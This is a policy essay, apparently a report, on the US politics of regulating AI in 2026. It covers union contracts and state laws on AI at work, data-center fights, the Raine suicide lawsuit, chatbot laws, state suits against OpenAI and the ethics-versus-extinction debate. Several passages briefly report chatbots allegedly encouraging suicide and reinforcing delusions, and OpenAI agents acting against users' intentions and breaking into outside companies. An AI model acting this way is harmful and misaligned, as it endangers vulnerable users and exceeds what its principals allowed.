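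The writers' contract stopped studios from using generative AI to replace writers. It also stopped them from making a writer rewrite an AI-generated script. Without that second rule, studios could have kept employing writers but paid them less, because rewrites generally pay less than original work. For example, if a studio pays $100,000 for an original script and $35,000 for a rewrite, it could have saved $65,000 by having a model produce a poor first draft and hiring a writer to fix it.

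The contract still allowed writers to use AI if the company agreed, but the company could not force them to. A company that gave a writer AI-generated material had to disclose that it was AI-generated. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train models on old scripts, and the guild only reserved the right to object.

Actors gained the right to decide whether a studio could make a digital replica of them, and to be paid if it did. They got less protection from synthetic performers, which are AI-made characters that don't copy any particular actor. A studio that wanted to use one in place of a human had to notify the union and bargain, but it did not need any actor's consent.

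These are real gains, but workers went months without pay to win them, and the gains covered only two well-organized professions in one industry. Both contracts also expired in 2026, so the unions had to bargain over AI again. Other unions are turning to bargaining too because federal rules are weak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026).

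### Laws on bosses, layoffs and drivers

California has gone furthest in turning such demands into law. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of bills sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). He had vetoed an earlier version of the main bill, SB 947, in 2025.

California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely mainly on one, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The law is narrower than the summary in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), which described it as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. An employer can still let software pick the people to fire, so the protection depends on whether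 the manager who confirms the choice examines the other evidence or just approves a long list.

Another of the new laws, AB 1883, restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions. The law might cover the software that scores a call center worker's voice. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

None of this stops an employer from replacing people, but a few other California laws do for particular jobs. The California State University may not replace its faculty with AI, public schools must employ human beings, and a business must provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. A union in the field sponsored each of these laws. They protect jobs directly, but only in occupations with a union strong enough to get its own bill passed.

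The Teamsters want similar protection for drivers. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that their president, Sean O'Brien, is campaigning to require a human "safety operator" in robotaxis and autonomous trucks. Such a rule might keep truck drivers like Ron Theusch in work, but it would also remove most of the reason to buy a driverless truck, since the owner would still have to pay an operator.

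Companies that make autonomous vehicles argue that human drivers kill and injure too many people to justify keeping them once the technology is safer. Chris Urmson, the chief executive of the self-driving truck company Aurora, adds that trucking is also dangerous for the driver. The Teamsters defend their rule partly on safety grounds, but that argument would fail if the vehicles proved safer on their own. The rule might then lead to more deaths, because requiring a paid operator would slow the replacement of human drivers. The union could still defend the rule as a way to protect jobs, but it would have to argue that the jobs justified any additional deaths.

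Reporting laws require much less of employers. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs and other job effects of AI to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would publish the totals (Warner, 2025). CIO Dive reported that the draft covered public companies and gave them 30 days after the end of each quarter to report. Hawley cited forecasts of 10 to 20% unemployment within five years, while Warner wanted to make sure that AI "drives opportunity".

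California's SB 951 is a state version of this idea. When AI wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff, the employer must say so in the advance notice that state law already required. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that three states now have some kind of disclosure rule.

Reporting laws don't save any jobs, and companies would have to judge which layoffs were due to AI. Those judgments are unreliable. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because investors like to hear about automation, or it may avoid mentioning AI because customers dislike hearing about it. Giella cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, in which employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Some of that rise may reflect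 a change in what companies are willing to say. A legal duty to report would at least give every company the same definition and a reason to apply it carefully.

### Does the AFL-CIO know what it wants?

The AFL-CIO has published principles on AI, and parts of them are quite specific. They include opt-in consent before employers collect data on workers, human review of automated decisions, and a right to appeal decisions about pay, scheduling, discipline, hiring and firing. The federation also wants advance notice of job cuts and financial penalties for AI companies and employers that harm workers. Merchant nonetheless told Understanding AI in the spring of 2026, several months after the principles were published, that if someone asked the head of the AFL-CIO what should happen with AI policy, "I don't think there would be a clear answer."

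Some of this is now law. SB 947 includes a form of human review, and SB 951 includes a form of notice. The federation has also tried to spread such laws beyond California. In August 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that an AFL-CIO task force was planning model bills for state leaders, and the June 2026 resolution calls for "worker-centered legislation in every state". At the federal level, the AFL-CIO's technology institute has helped write a series of policy briefs, including the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*.

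Unions also want to stop Congress from overriding the state laws they have won. In the spring of 2026, the AFL-CIO and about 40 other organizations asked Congress to make any federal AI law "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could add stronger protections (Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). By then, Congress had declined more than once to preempt state AI laws. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (2026), Tom Perriello, a candidate for Congress, compared preemption to the North American Free Trade Agreement, which many union members see as a symbol of what went wrong with trade.

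So Merchant's remark is wrong about workplace policy, where the federation has a detailed answer, but more accurate about AI development as a whole. The resolution says that working people should decide "how and whether" companies develop AI, but none of its eight principles would let them decide whether companies develop it. Bargaining rights and a seat in research programs would let workers influence a technology but not refuse it. The federation also has no single demand as simple as a pause, partly because its members disagree about whether the AI industry should grow.

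### Construction unions and the data center boom

The disagreement is sharpest over data centers. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, was almost 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In July, data centers accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction. One electricians' local in Northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of them. One union representative told Fortune (2026) that data centers "create a hell of a lot of construction jobs".

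Construction unions oppose moratoriums on building data centers. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. Trade unions including the electricians and plumbers have since joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in an alliance to fight moratoriums, Bomey reports. When New York imposed a one-year moratorium, the president of a Long Island construction union council objected that the state already had safeguards and that the ban would put the region at a disadvantage (Aracich, *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums*, 2026).

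The construction unions don't reject every rule. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* describes a group of building trades unions and businesses that wants "common-sense" regulation. The AFL-CIO resolution, which the construction unions find acceptable, would make data centers conserve water and energy, pay their fair share of the costs and use union labor. But opposition can extend to limits short of a ban. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, told Fortune that her bill to regulate data centers struggled to attract Democratic support because it was competing with a union-backed bill that she considered weaker.

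Other unionists think this is shortsighted. After an official of the Virginia electricians' local defended data centers in the *New York Times*, Tyler Turner, who leads a union of office workers, replied that labor should unite against them because of the technology they make possible. Stephen Lerner, in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), made a similar appeal after the midterm elections. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests a compromise in which construction unions use their position to demand safety measures and job protection from AI companies.

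An electrician who followed Turner's argument would give up a job that exists now, and office workers would gain very little, because a company refused by her town could build its data center elsewhere. A national moratorium would be harder to avoid, so her sacrifice would help office workers more. But even unions with no members on building sites have been reluctant to support one. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented his moratorium bill, yet her union does not support a national moratorium. The union runs a training program for teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

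### Why actors supported a bill about catastrophe

In 2024, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow plans to prevent catastrophic harm, and to be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued developers who broke these rules. Nothing in the bill would have protected actors' jobs or likenesses, so the union's reason for endorsing it is not obvious.

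SAG-AFTRA's endorsement was probably partly strategic. The union was backing two other bills in the same session, both on digital replicas, and Newsom signed them less than two weeks before he vetoed SB 1047. A union that wants the state to regulate AI benefits from establishing that the state may do so, and from having allies when its own bills come up. The bills also share the principle that companies should be legally responsible for what they do with AI. Union leaders may also have feared a catastrophe. The endorsement is consistent with all of these reasons, so it isn't enough to determine which mattered most.

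SB 1047 would also have put its costs on AI developers and none on actors, whereas a moratorium on data centers would take work from electricians. This may be why unions and safety groups find it easier to sign the same letter than to support the same moratorium. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence, signed the unions' letter on preemption, although the letter is almost entirely about workers.

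Labor leaders have continued to borrow arguments about human survival since 2024. In September 2026, Weingarten wrote that warnings of rogue AI agents wiping out humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. But Merchant said that Sanders's remarks about human survival had alienated some people on the labor left, many of whom think the companies exaggerate what AI can do.

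### If the jobs don't disappear

In a survey of 1,330 US citizens conducted between February 17 and March 20, 41% of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or reduce their hours (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026). Among those workers, 50% of Democrats, 41% of independents and 32% of Republicans were worried. The gap between the parties is too wide to attribute to chance, even though each group contained only a few hundred workers. Democrats may hold more of the office jobs that AI can do, although occupation does not predict who supports regulation.

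In the same survey, 65% of all respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If employed respondents agreed at the same rate, then at least 24% of them, more than a third of the employed supporters, wanted more regulation without being worried about their own work. Some of these supporters are surely worried about other people's jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, the share of adults who gave high priority to protecting American workers was roughly twice the share of workers in the Annenberg survey who worried about their own work.

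Employment research so far only partly supports the fear. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Both results can be right because the countries differ and a problem among young workers in a few occupations can be hard to see in national totals. Experts interviewed for Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) expected AI to do more to change people's tasks than to cause mass unemployment.

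Some of labor's proposals would lose their purpose if mass job loss never came. Senator Ron Wyden's bill would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks only if the jobless rate jumped (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, which the Teamsters and Weingarten have praised, would tax the industry to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net (Senator Mark Kelly, *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). Voters would probably see less need for Kelly's bill if few people lost their jobs.

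Support for limits on surveillance and automated firing should last longer, because those practices harm people who keep their jobs. In a poll promoted by the AFL-CIO, 85% agreed that workers must know if AI is monitoring them, and 79% said employers shouldn't use AI without meaningful human oversight (The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*). These numbers probably overstate how much voters care, since few people would argue for secret monitoring, but neither answer depends on a forecast about unemployment.

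AI could also reduce employment slowly, as companies hire fewer people. A company that stops recruiting graduates but lays nobody off sends no notice under SB 951, and the people it would have hired may never learn that AI was the reason. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this problem, because the same law directs the state's employment department to study how AI affects hiring.

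## Regulation to protect children and others from harm now

Parents, state attorneys general, privacy groups and AI ethics researchers base their case for regulation on harm that has already happened to identifiable people, so it doesn't depend on forecasts of unemployment or extinction. They want AI companies held responsible in the same way as companies that sell dangerous toys or lie about drugs, and most see no need for a new theory of law.

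### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in Southern California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for schoolwork in September 2024. About a week after his death, his parents got into his phone, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media, and found months of conversations in which he had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), wrote, "We only found out by chance," in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his September 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

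The parents had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. Their claims come mostly from ordinary product law. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The defect can be in the design or a missing warning, and Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* alleges both. It also claims negligence and unfair business practices.

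The parents say that ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm in 2022, but that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to help users "feel heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation. The change came, they say, five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Adam later used. They also blame the product's memory of personal details, its imitation of empathy and its tendency to agree with the user. By their count, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April. If they are right about the instructions, they can show when OpenAI decided to drop a safer design it had already used.

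OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's reply that the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The father testified that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as his son did. Both counts can be accurate, since a message that gives a hotline number also mentions suicide. Neither count shows whether Adam would have lived if the chatbot had refused to continue, which is the hardest thing for his parents to prove.

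The Raines want the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, refuse requests for methods of self-harm and warn about psychological dependency, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025). In the Senate they also asked that OpenAI either guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o. Product law doesn't usually require such a guarantee, because it allows companies to sell cars and ladders that sometimes kill people. Raine (2025) also demanded openness in written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record*, so that no company could "hide behind fine print" to conceal evidence of harm to children.

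OpenAI disputes that product law applies at all. A California court coordinated twelve similar cases against the company in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, including one from a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died in April. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service and not a product. If the court agrees, the families could not claim strict liability and would have to rely on claims such as negligence. Existing law would then look less adequate, which would strengthen the case for new statutes.

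### Chatbot laws and the Take It Down Act

Legislators have acted without waiting for the courts. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots in 2026. By September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing, often personal conversations with their users. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. New York passed its first such law before the Raines sued, so their case strengthened an existing movement.

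Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that the twelve laws differ in detail but have a common core of rules on telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to users in crisis, and preventing chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The rule about professionals extends to software an old rule that people without a license can't claim to be doctors. The rules on crises come closest to what the Raines wanted.

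Later laws go further. In September 2026, California required chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they had tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. Another law from that month limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. On October 28, New York banned developers from using a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" with anyone under 18. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the state can seek money, destruction of data or shutdown of the chatbot.

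Congress has acted on a different present harm, the publication of intimate images without consent. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes this a federal crime, including when the images are deepfakes (realistic images made with AI). Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The act passed with wide support in both parties and an endorsement from Melania Trump, and a campaigner for AI safeguards called it "pretty unobjectionably good", as Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. It puts duties on the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them, but doesn't stop companies from selling the software used to make them.

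### The attorneys general

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving parents and the public by saying its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they cite encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and the reinforcement of delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, a long-standing concern of privacy groups.

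Suing under deception law helps the states because they generally have to prove that a company misled consumers, not that its product caused a particular death. They can therefore avoid much of the argument over causation that the Raines face. The approach has also worked before, when Meta settled similar claims by the states about teenagers and social media in August. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) puts the states' winnings from Meta at $942 million.

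OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" age-based protections, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August, and that it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It has a point, because a judgment against OpenAI, unlike a statute, would not bind the makers of other chatbots.

Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. Democrats have brought similar cases. On November 17, the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) announced a $2.035 billion action over danger to children and false assurances to parents. Still, Republican officials do not usually lead campaigns against large American companies.

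### Why conservatives join

Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, told Woolf that she wanted Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state" to avoid holding back innovation. But she also wanted guardrails, above all for children, and objected to companies that "beta-test on our kids". She was a teacher and school counselor for more than 20 years before entering politics, and is now watching her own children raise theirs with this technology around.

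Someone who favors light regulation can accept a beta test, in which a company releases an unfinished product to learn from what goes wrong, when the users are adults who can choose a risky product and bear the consequences. Children can't make that choice in the same sense, and parents can't make it for them if they don't know what the product does. The Raines, for example, thought ChatGPT was a study tool. Conservatives who would oppose a new federal agency already accept age limits on alcohol and tobacco, and a chatbot rule for minors would extend the same principle.

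Matthew Raine made nearly the same complaint about testing on the public. He quoted Altman as saying that companies should release AI systems to the world and get "feedback while the stakes are relatively low", and asked, "low stakes for who?" The safety argument for Altman's policy is that a company may learn things from real users that it can't learn in a laboratory. Paxton and Raine object that the public bears the harm while the company learns.

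Florida's proposed AI Bill of Rights, backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, would require a parent's consent for a child to have a companion chatbot account. Conservatives can support this more easily than a general ban because it leaves the decision to parents. The state senate passed the bill, but the speaker of the house refused to hold a vote on it.

### Objections

Opponents worry that officials will use child protection for other purposes. The best-known dispute concerns the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Spitfire News reports that its Republican co-sponsor, Senator Marsha Blackburn, strongly implied that the bill's real purpose was to keep children from becoming transgender by limiting what they could read about LGBTQ people. An official who believed such material harms children could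 use a broad duty of care to press platforms to remove it.

In 2024 the sponsors changed the bill so that state attorneys general could not enforce the duty of care, and several LGBTQ groups dropped their opposition. The change left enforcement to a federal agency, which does little to reassure people who distrust the Trump administration. More precise drafting is a better way to limit officials' discretion. New York's list of forbidden chatbot features leaves less room for interpretation than a general duty to prevent harm, although a legislature could put objectionable prohibitions on such a list.

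Child protection laws can also burden speech, including adults' speech. A company can't treat minors differently unless it knows which users are minors, and it may ask every user for an identity document to find out. Spitfire News notes that hackers have already stolen such data, affecting tens of thousands of people. People may also avoid asking a chatbot about their health or politics if they have to give their name first. At a New York town hall held by Humans First, a group that supports the Florida bill, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked if mass surveillance worried them. The Take It Down Act also burdens speech, because a platform with 48 hours to judge a complaint has good reason to delete the content before checking whether the complaint is valid.

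Supporters can reply that much of what they want needs no age check. A chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and respond safely to a suicidal user without knowing the user's age. A deception suit only holds a company to its own claims about safety. This answers the objection for some rules, but not for a parental consent law like Florida's or the age verification that the Raines requested.

People who fear catastrophe object instead that these laws don't address the largest risks, and that legislators might think regulating chatbots is enough. That is possible, but a limited law still helps the people it covers, and general consumer law can cover more than it first appears to. The eight states' suits also cite agents that act against their users' intentions, along with OpenAI's admissions about hacking by its agents, and Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. California's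 child safety audits could give the state some practice at independent inspection, which supporters of frontier safety rules also want.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Many researchers in AI ethics make the opposite complaint. They study harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and the misuse of personal data, while AI safety researchers concentrate on catastrophic risk. The two communities overlap, but their disagreement became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced models. Ethics researchers objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and ignored harm the industry was already doing, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*.

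Their charge rests on two claims. The first is that attention is limited, so hearings and research money devoted to extinction can't help someone whom a biased system has refused a loan. The second is that talk of extinction suits the companies, because it makes their products sound immensely powerful and places the danger in the future, so nobody can sue them for it yet. The editors of *Nature* similarly called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that criticism. Bristow and colleagues accept that companies can exploit such narratives for profit, whether or not the risk is real, but they reject the picture of two opposed camps because many people's views fit neither.

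Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the charge with three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3, balancing the samples for gender and ideology. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they occurred.

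The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
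| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted the *p*-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Only one of the seven changes is a decrease. It just misses the threshold, and it did not appear in the larger Study 3. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

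The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make ordinary people care less about present harm. But participants could rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, while a legislature has limited time. If a committee can hold ten hearings a year and gives six to extinction, four remain for everything else, however much its members care about both. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the AI safety side, therefore goes too far when it concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also finds that the study counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

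State legislatures provided some evidence on that point in 2026, when they took up nearly 100 chatbot bills while warnings of catastrophe were unusually prominent. Levy reports that states were acting on children, employers and catastrophic risk at the same time. Concern about extinction clearly did not crowd out child safety, but it may have crowded out other issues, and so may concern about child safety. Biased lending systems, for example, have no equivalent of the Raines' testimony, and their victims may never learn that software turned them down.

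## Opposition to the technology, its owners and its data centers

Some people would still object to AI if every model passed its safety tests, no worker lost a job and no chatbot harmed a child. Their reasons differ, though commentators often call them all "anti-tech". Some think a machine should not imitate a person, or that nobody should build AI at all. Others distrust the companies and billionaires who own it. Many don't want a data center near their homes.

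Opponents differ in what would satisfy them. Someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to act as a friend would object to a chatbot from a charity as much as to one from Meta. Someone who distrusts billionaires might happily use the same chatbot if a public library ran it. A resident who worries about data center noise may use ChatGPT every day, and may have no complaint once the developer moves the building twenty miles away.

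### Machines that imitate people

Joe Allen, who works with Steve Bannon on the *War Room* podcast, told Woolf that he considers building AI "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Allen calls himself a heterodox Christian and not a fundamentalist. He believes developers want to copy the human mind and then make something greater, "a de facto God". He thinks even a committed atheist should find this disturbing.

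Part of Allen's argument does not depend on religion. If a company built a mind wiser than any person and it treated everybody well, someone who feared only catastrophe would have nothing left to fear. Allen's objection would still apply, because people would have created a superior to themselves and their own judgment would no longer matter much.

Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gave Woolf a similar account of evangelical concern. He said evangelicals believe that God created people in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, and that nothing should supersede them. His impression is that this belief is "the crux of what is going on on the right". Angela Paxton, the Texas senator who opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, talked to Woolf about children.

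Pope Leo XIV made the best-known religious case in May 2026 in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. He warned that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel and turn people into data points, according to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026). He bases this warning on the belief that people always amount to more than their achievements, their data and "any possible technical simulation", according to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). If that is right, an employer who judges a worker by her data profile misses part of who she is, and even a chatbot that imitates affection well gives its user something false.

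The Institute for Family Studies' *AI lovers are coming but we don't have to accept them* raises a similar worry about romance. In the institute's research with the pollster YouGov, 7% of Gen Z adults were open to having an AI romantic partner, and 23% thought AI could replace real romantic relationships. The institute argues that if these young adults are right, only "predatory Big Tech companies" would benefit.

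Jeff Grenell, a pastor who trains other pastors, tells his students that AI may write a sermon's outline but not its manuscript, because he thinks a sermon should come from the preacher's mind and heart. Many atheists would probably say the same of a eulogy or a love letter. The words matter partly because someone took the trouble to find them, and a machine's letter would lack that effort even if it were better written.

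Critics of this view usually reply that adults can decide for themselves what a relationship or a sermon is for. A lonely man may be better off with a chatbot than with nobody, and banning it would impose a view of human life he may not share. Companion chatbot laws mostly avoid this conflict for adults by requiring companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Disclosure won't satisfy people who think the imitation itself is wrong, since a chatbot can display the notice and still tell the user it loves him.

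Religious concern doesn't always mean wanting less AI. Grenell and other Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 to call for caution, but they said they did "not want to see the AI revolution slowing". They wanted it to accelerate "responsibly".

### Who owns the machines

Critics on the left mostly object to the technology's owners. In his 2023 book *Blood in the Machine*, the labor writer Brian Merchant defended the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

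The original Luddites were skilled machine operators, though "Luddite" now means someone who fears new technology or can't use it. They broke the machines of employers who used them to cut pay, hire untrained workers and make shoddy goods, and often spared other employers' machines. They could not vote, and unions were illegal, so they had few lawful ways to object. In 1812, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death.

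Modern defenders of the Luddites can accept that textile machinery eventually made nearly everyone richer. They point out that mill owners received the gains first, that many of the workers harmed by the machinery never received any, and that a different law could have divided the gains differently. On this view, the important question about AI is who decides how to use it and who gets the money.

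Roger McNamee, himself a venture capitalist, blames American policy since the Reagan years, which he told Woolf has shielded capital from taxes and regulation and given corporations "all the benefits of humanity without any of the responsibilities". He also shares the suspicion that talk of extinction is salesmanship, because he thinks a language model only applies statistics to old data and could not threaten anyone's survival. That argument is weak, because the OpenAI agents that broke into outside companies in July 2026 also ran on language models, so being statistical evidently doesn't make a model harmless. But his complaint about corporate power doesn't depend on his being right about extinction.

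People who worry about power also see a problem for democracy. Voters can remove a senator but not the head of an AI company, who may decide what hundreds of millions of people can do with a product and can spend a fortune on elections. The Pope, who also objects to what AI imitates, shares this concern. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) says the document directly criticizes the power of Big Tech and warns about inequality and weakened democracy. Leo signed it exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers.

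*‘There Is One Fight’* (Koebler, 2026), published the morning after the midterms, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Koebler is angry that the people who suffer the bad things have no say, while the people who decide get richer, and complains that the AI companies have been setting their own terms. Defenders of the companies could answer that societies accept this sort of bargain with cars and medicines, but governments set the terms on which companies sell those products.

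Koebler also called the election a wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview, which is too strong. Only 1% of voters in a poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, said AI drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, though, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

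People who accept the argument about ownership may want higher taxes on AI companies, limits on their political spending, or public ownership of some models. An independent safety test would do little to address their concern, because it would not change who owns the model.

### Electricity, water and land

Data centers use a great deal of electricity, and utilities sometimes charge all their customers for the new equipment needed to supply it. Suppose a utility builds power lines for a data center and charges its customers $60 million a year to recover the cost. If regulators assign half of that to the area's 500,000 households, each pays an extra $60 a year for lines it did not need. If the data center pays the full $60 million, the lines need not raise household bills. Lorraine McAvoy, who lived near a proposed 250-megawatt site, suspected that the bill would go to "the consumers of the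 utility" (Fortune, 2026). The developer later dropped the project.

Microsoft and other large companies have pledged not to pass on the increases in electricity costs. Residents can reasonably want that pledge written into law, because a company can abandon a pledge and households can't easily change their electric utility. They can want this without opposing data centers. In Georgia, Democrats won seats on the state's Public Service Commission for the first time in over 20 years by promising lower electricity rates.

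The argument about water is weaker but more common. The news site Heatmap found that water use was the most common reason for local opposition, raised in more than 40% of contested cases, according to Gizmodo's *Data center project cancellations quadrupled in 2025 as locals fight back*. Nationally, the fear is greatly exaggerated. Understanding AI notes that data centers don't use much water compared with factories, agriculture or leisure.

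A single large data center could still strain a small town's water system in a dry summer, even if it made no visible difference to national water use. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, recently decided to require their approval for any development that would use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. That much water would supply nearly 1,700 homes, at about 300 gallons a day per household. A data center's water use depends heavily on its design, since some cooling systems evaporate large amounts of water and others recirculate it. So residents have good reason to ask how much water a particular data center would use, but not to assume that data centers in general are depleting the country's water supply.

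Gizmodo also cites a study by the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, which found above-average air pollution within a mile of data centers that the Environmental Protection Agency regulates. Developers may choose places that are already industrial, so this finding alone doesn't show that the data centers caused the pollution. But on-site diesel generators do emit pollutants, and people who already live with dirty air have more reason to refuse another source of it. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points out that Black environmental organizers had been fighting this battle for years.

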